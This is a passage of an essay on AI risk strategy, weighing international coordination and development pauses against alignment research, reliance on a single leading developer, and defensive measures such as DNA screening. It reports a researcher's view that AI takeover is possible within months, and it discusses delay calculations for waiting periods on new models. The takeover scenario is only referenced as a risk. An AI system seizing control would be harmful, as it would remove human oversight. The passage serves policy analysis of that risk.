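Alignment researchers may have little time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 days before using each new model for AI research would delay superintelligence by only about four months, well short of the extra year or two he has in mind. Anthropic's present 14-day wait, applied the same way, would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. To gain a year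 or two, the leading companies would need to agree on a much stricter rule.

A solution to alignment is also not enough unless everyone who can build superintelligence uses it. If it made a model slower or less capable, some developers would be tempted to leave it out. Someone who relies on alignment alone therefore has to hope that the solution has neither effect, or that somebody makes those developers use it.

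Relying on one careful developer instead of negotiating works only if that developer's lead is longer than the time it takes to make superintelligence safe. The developer must also keep its own government from taking over the project and rivals from stealing or attacking it. Even then, it would have to stop everyone else from building an unsafe superintelligence later. It could do so by agreement, which would require negotiation after all, or by force, which would make it a more powerful enforcer than any treaty body.

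Defences need the least coordination, because a country can adopt measures like DNA screening whatever its rivals do. They are worth having even if every negotiation fails, but they would do much less against a superintelligence, which a single careless builder anywhere could create.

An attempt at coordination does compete with these plans for money and talent. If a campaign drew away researchers who would otherwise have lowered the risk by a percentage point, that point would count toward h and would also reduce the benefit of success. But few treaty lawyers or arms inspectors would otherwise be working on alignment.

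Comparing plans by their separate chances of success can mislead when one plan depends on another. Someone might give a treaty a 7% chance and alignment a 40% chance, and conclude that all the effort should go into alignment. But the 40% might assume that a treaty allows ten more years of research, and the chance without those years might be only 10%.
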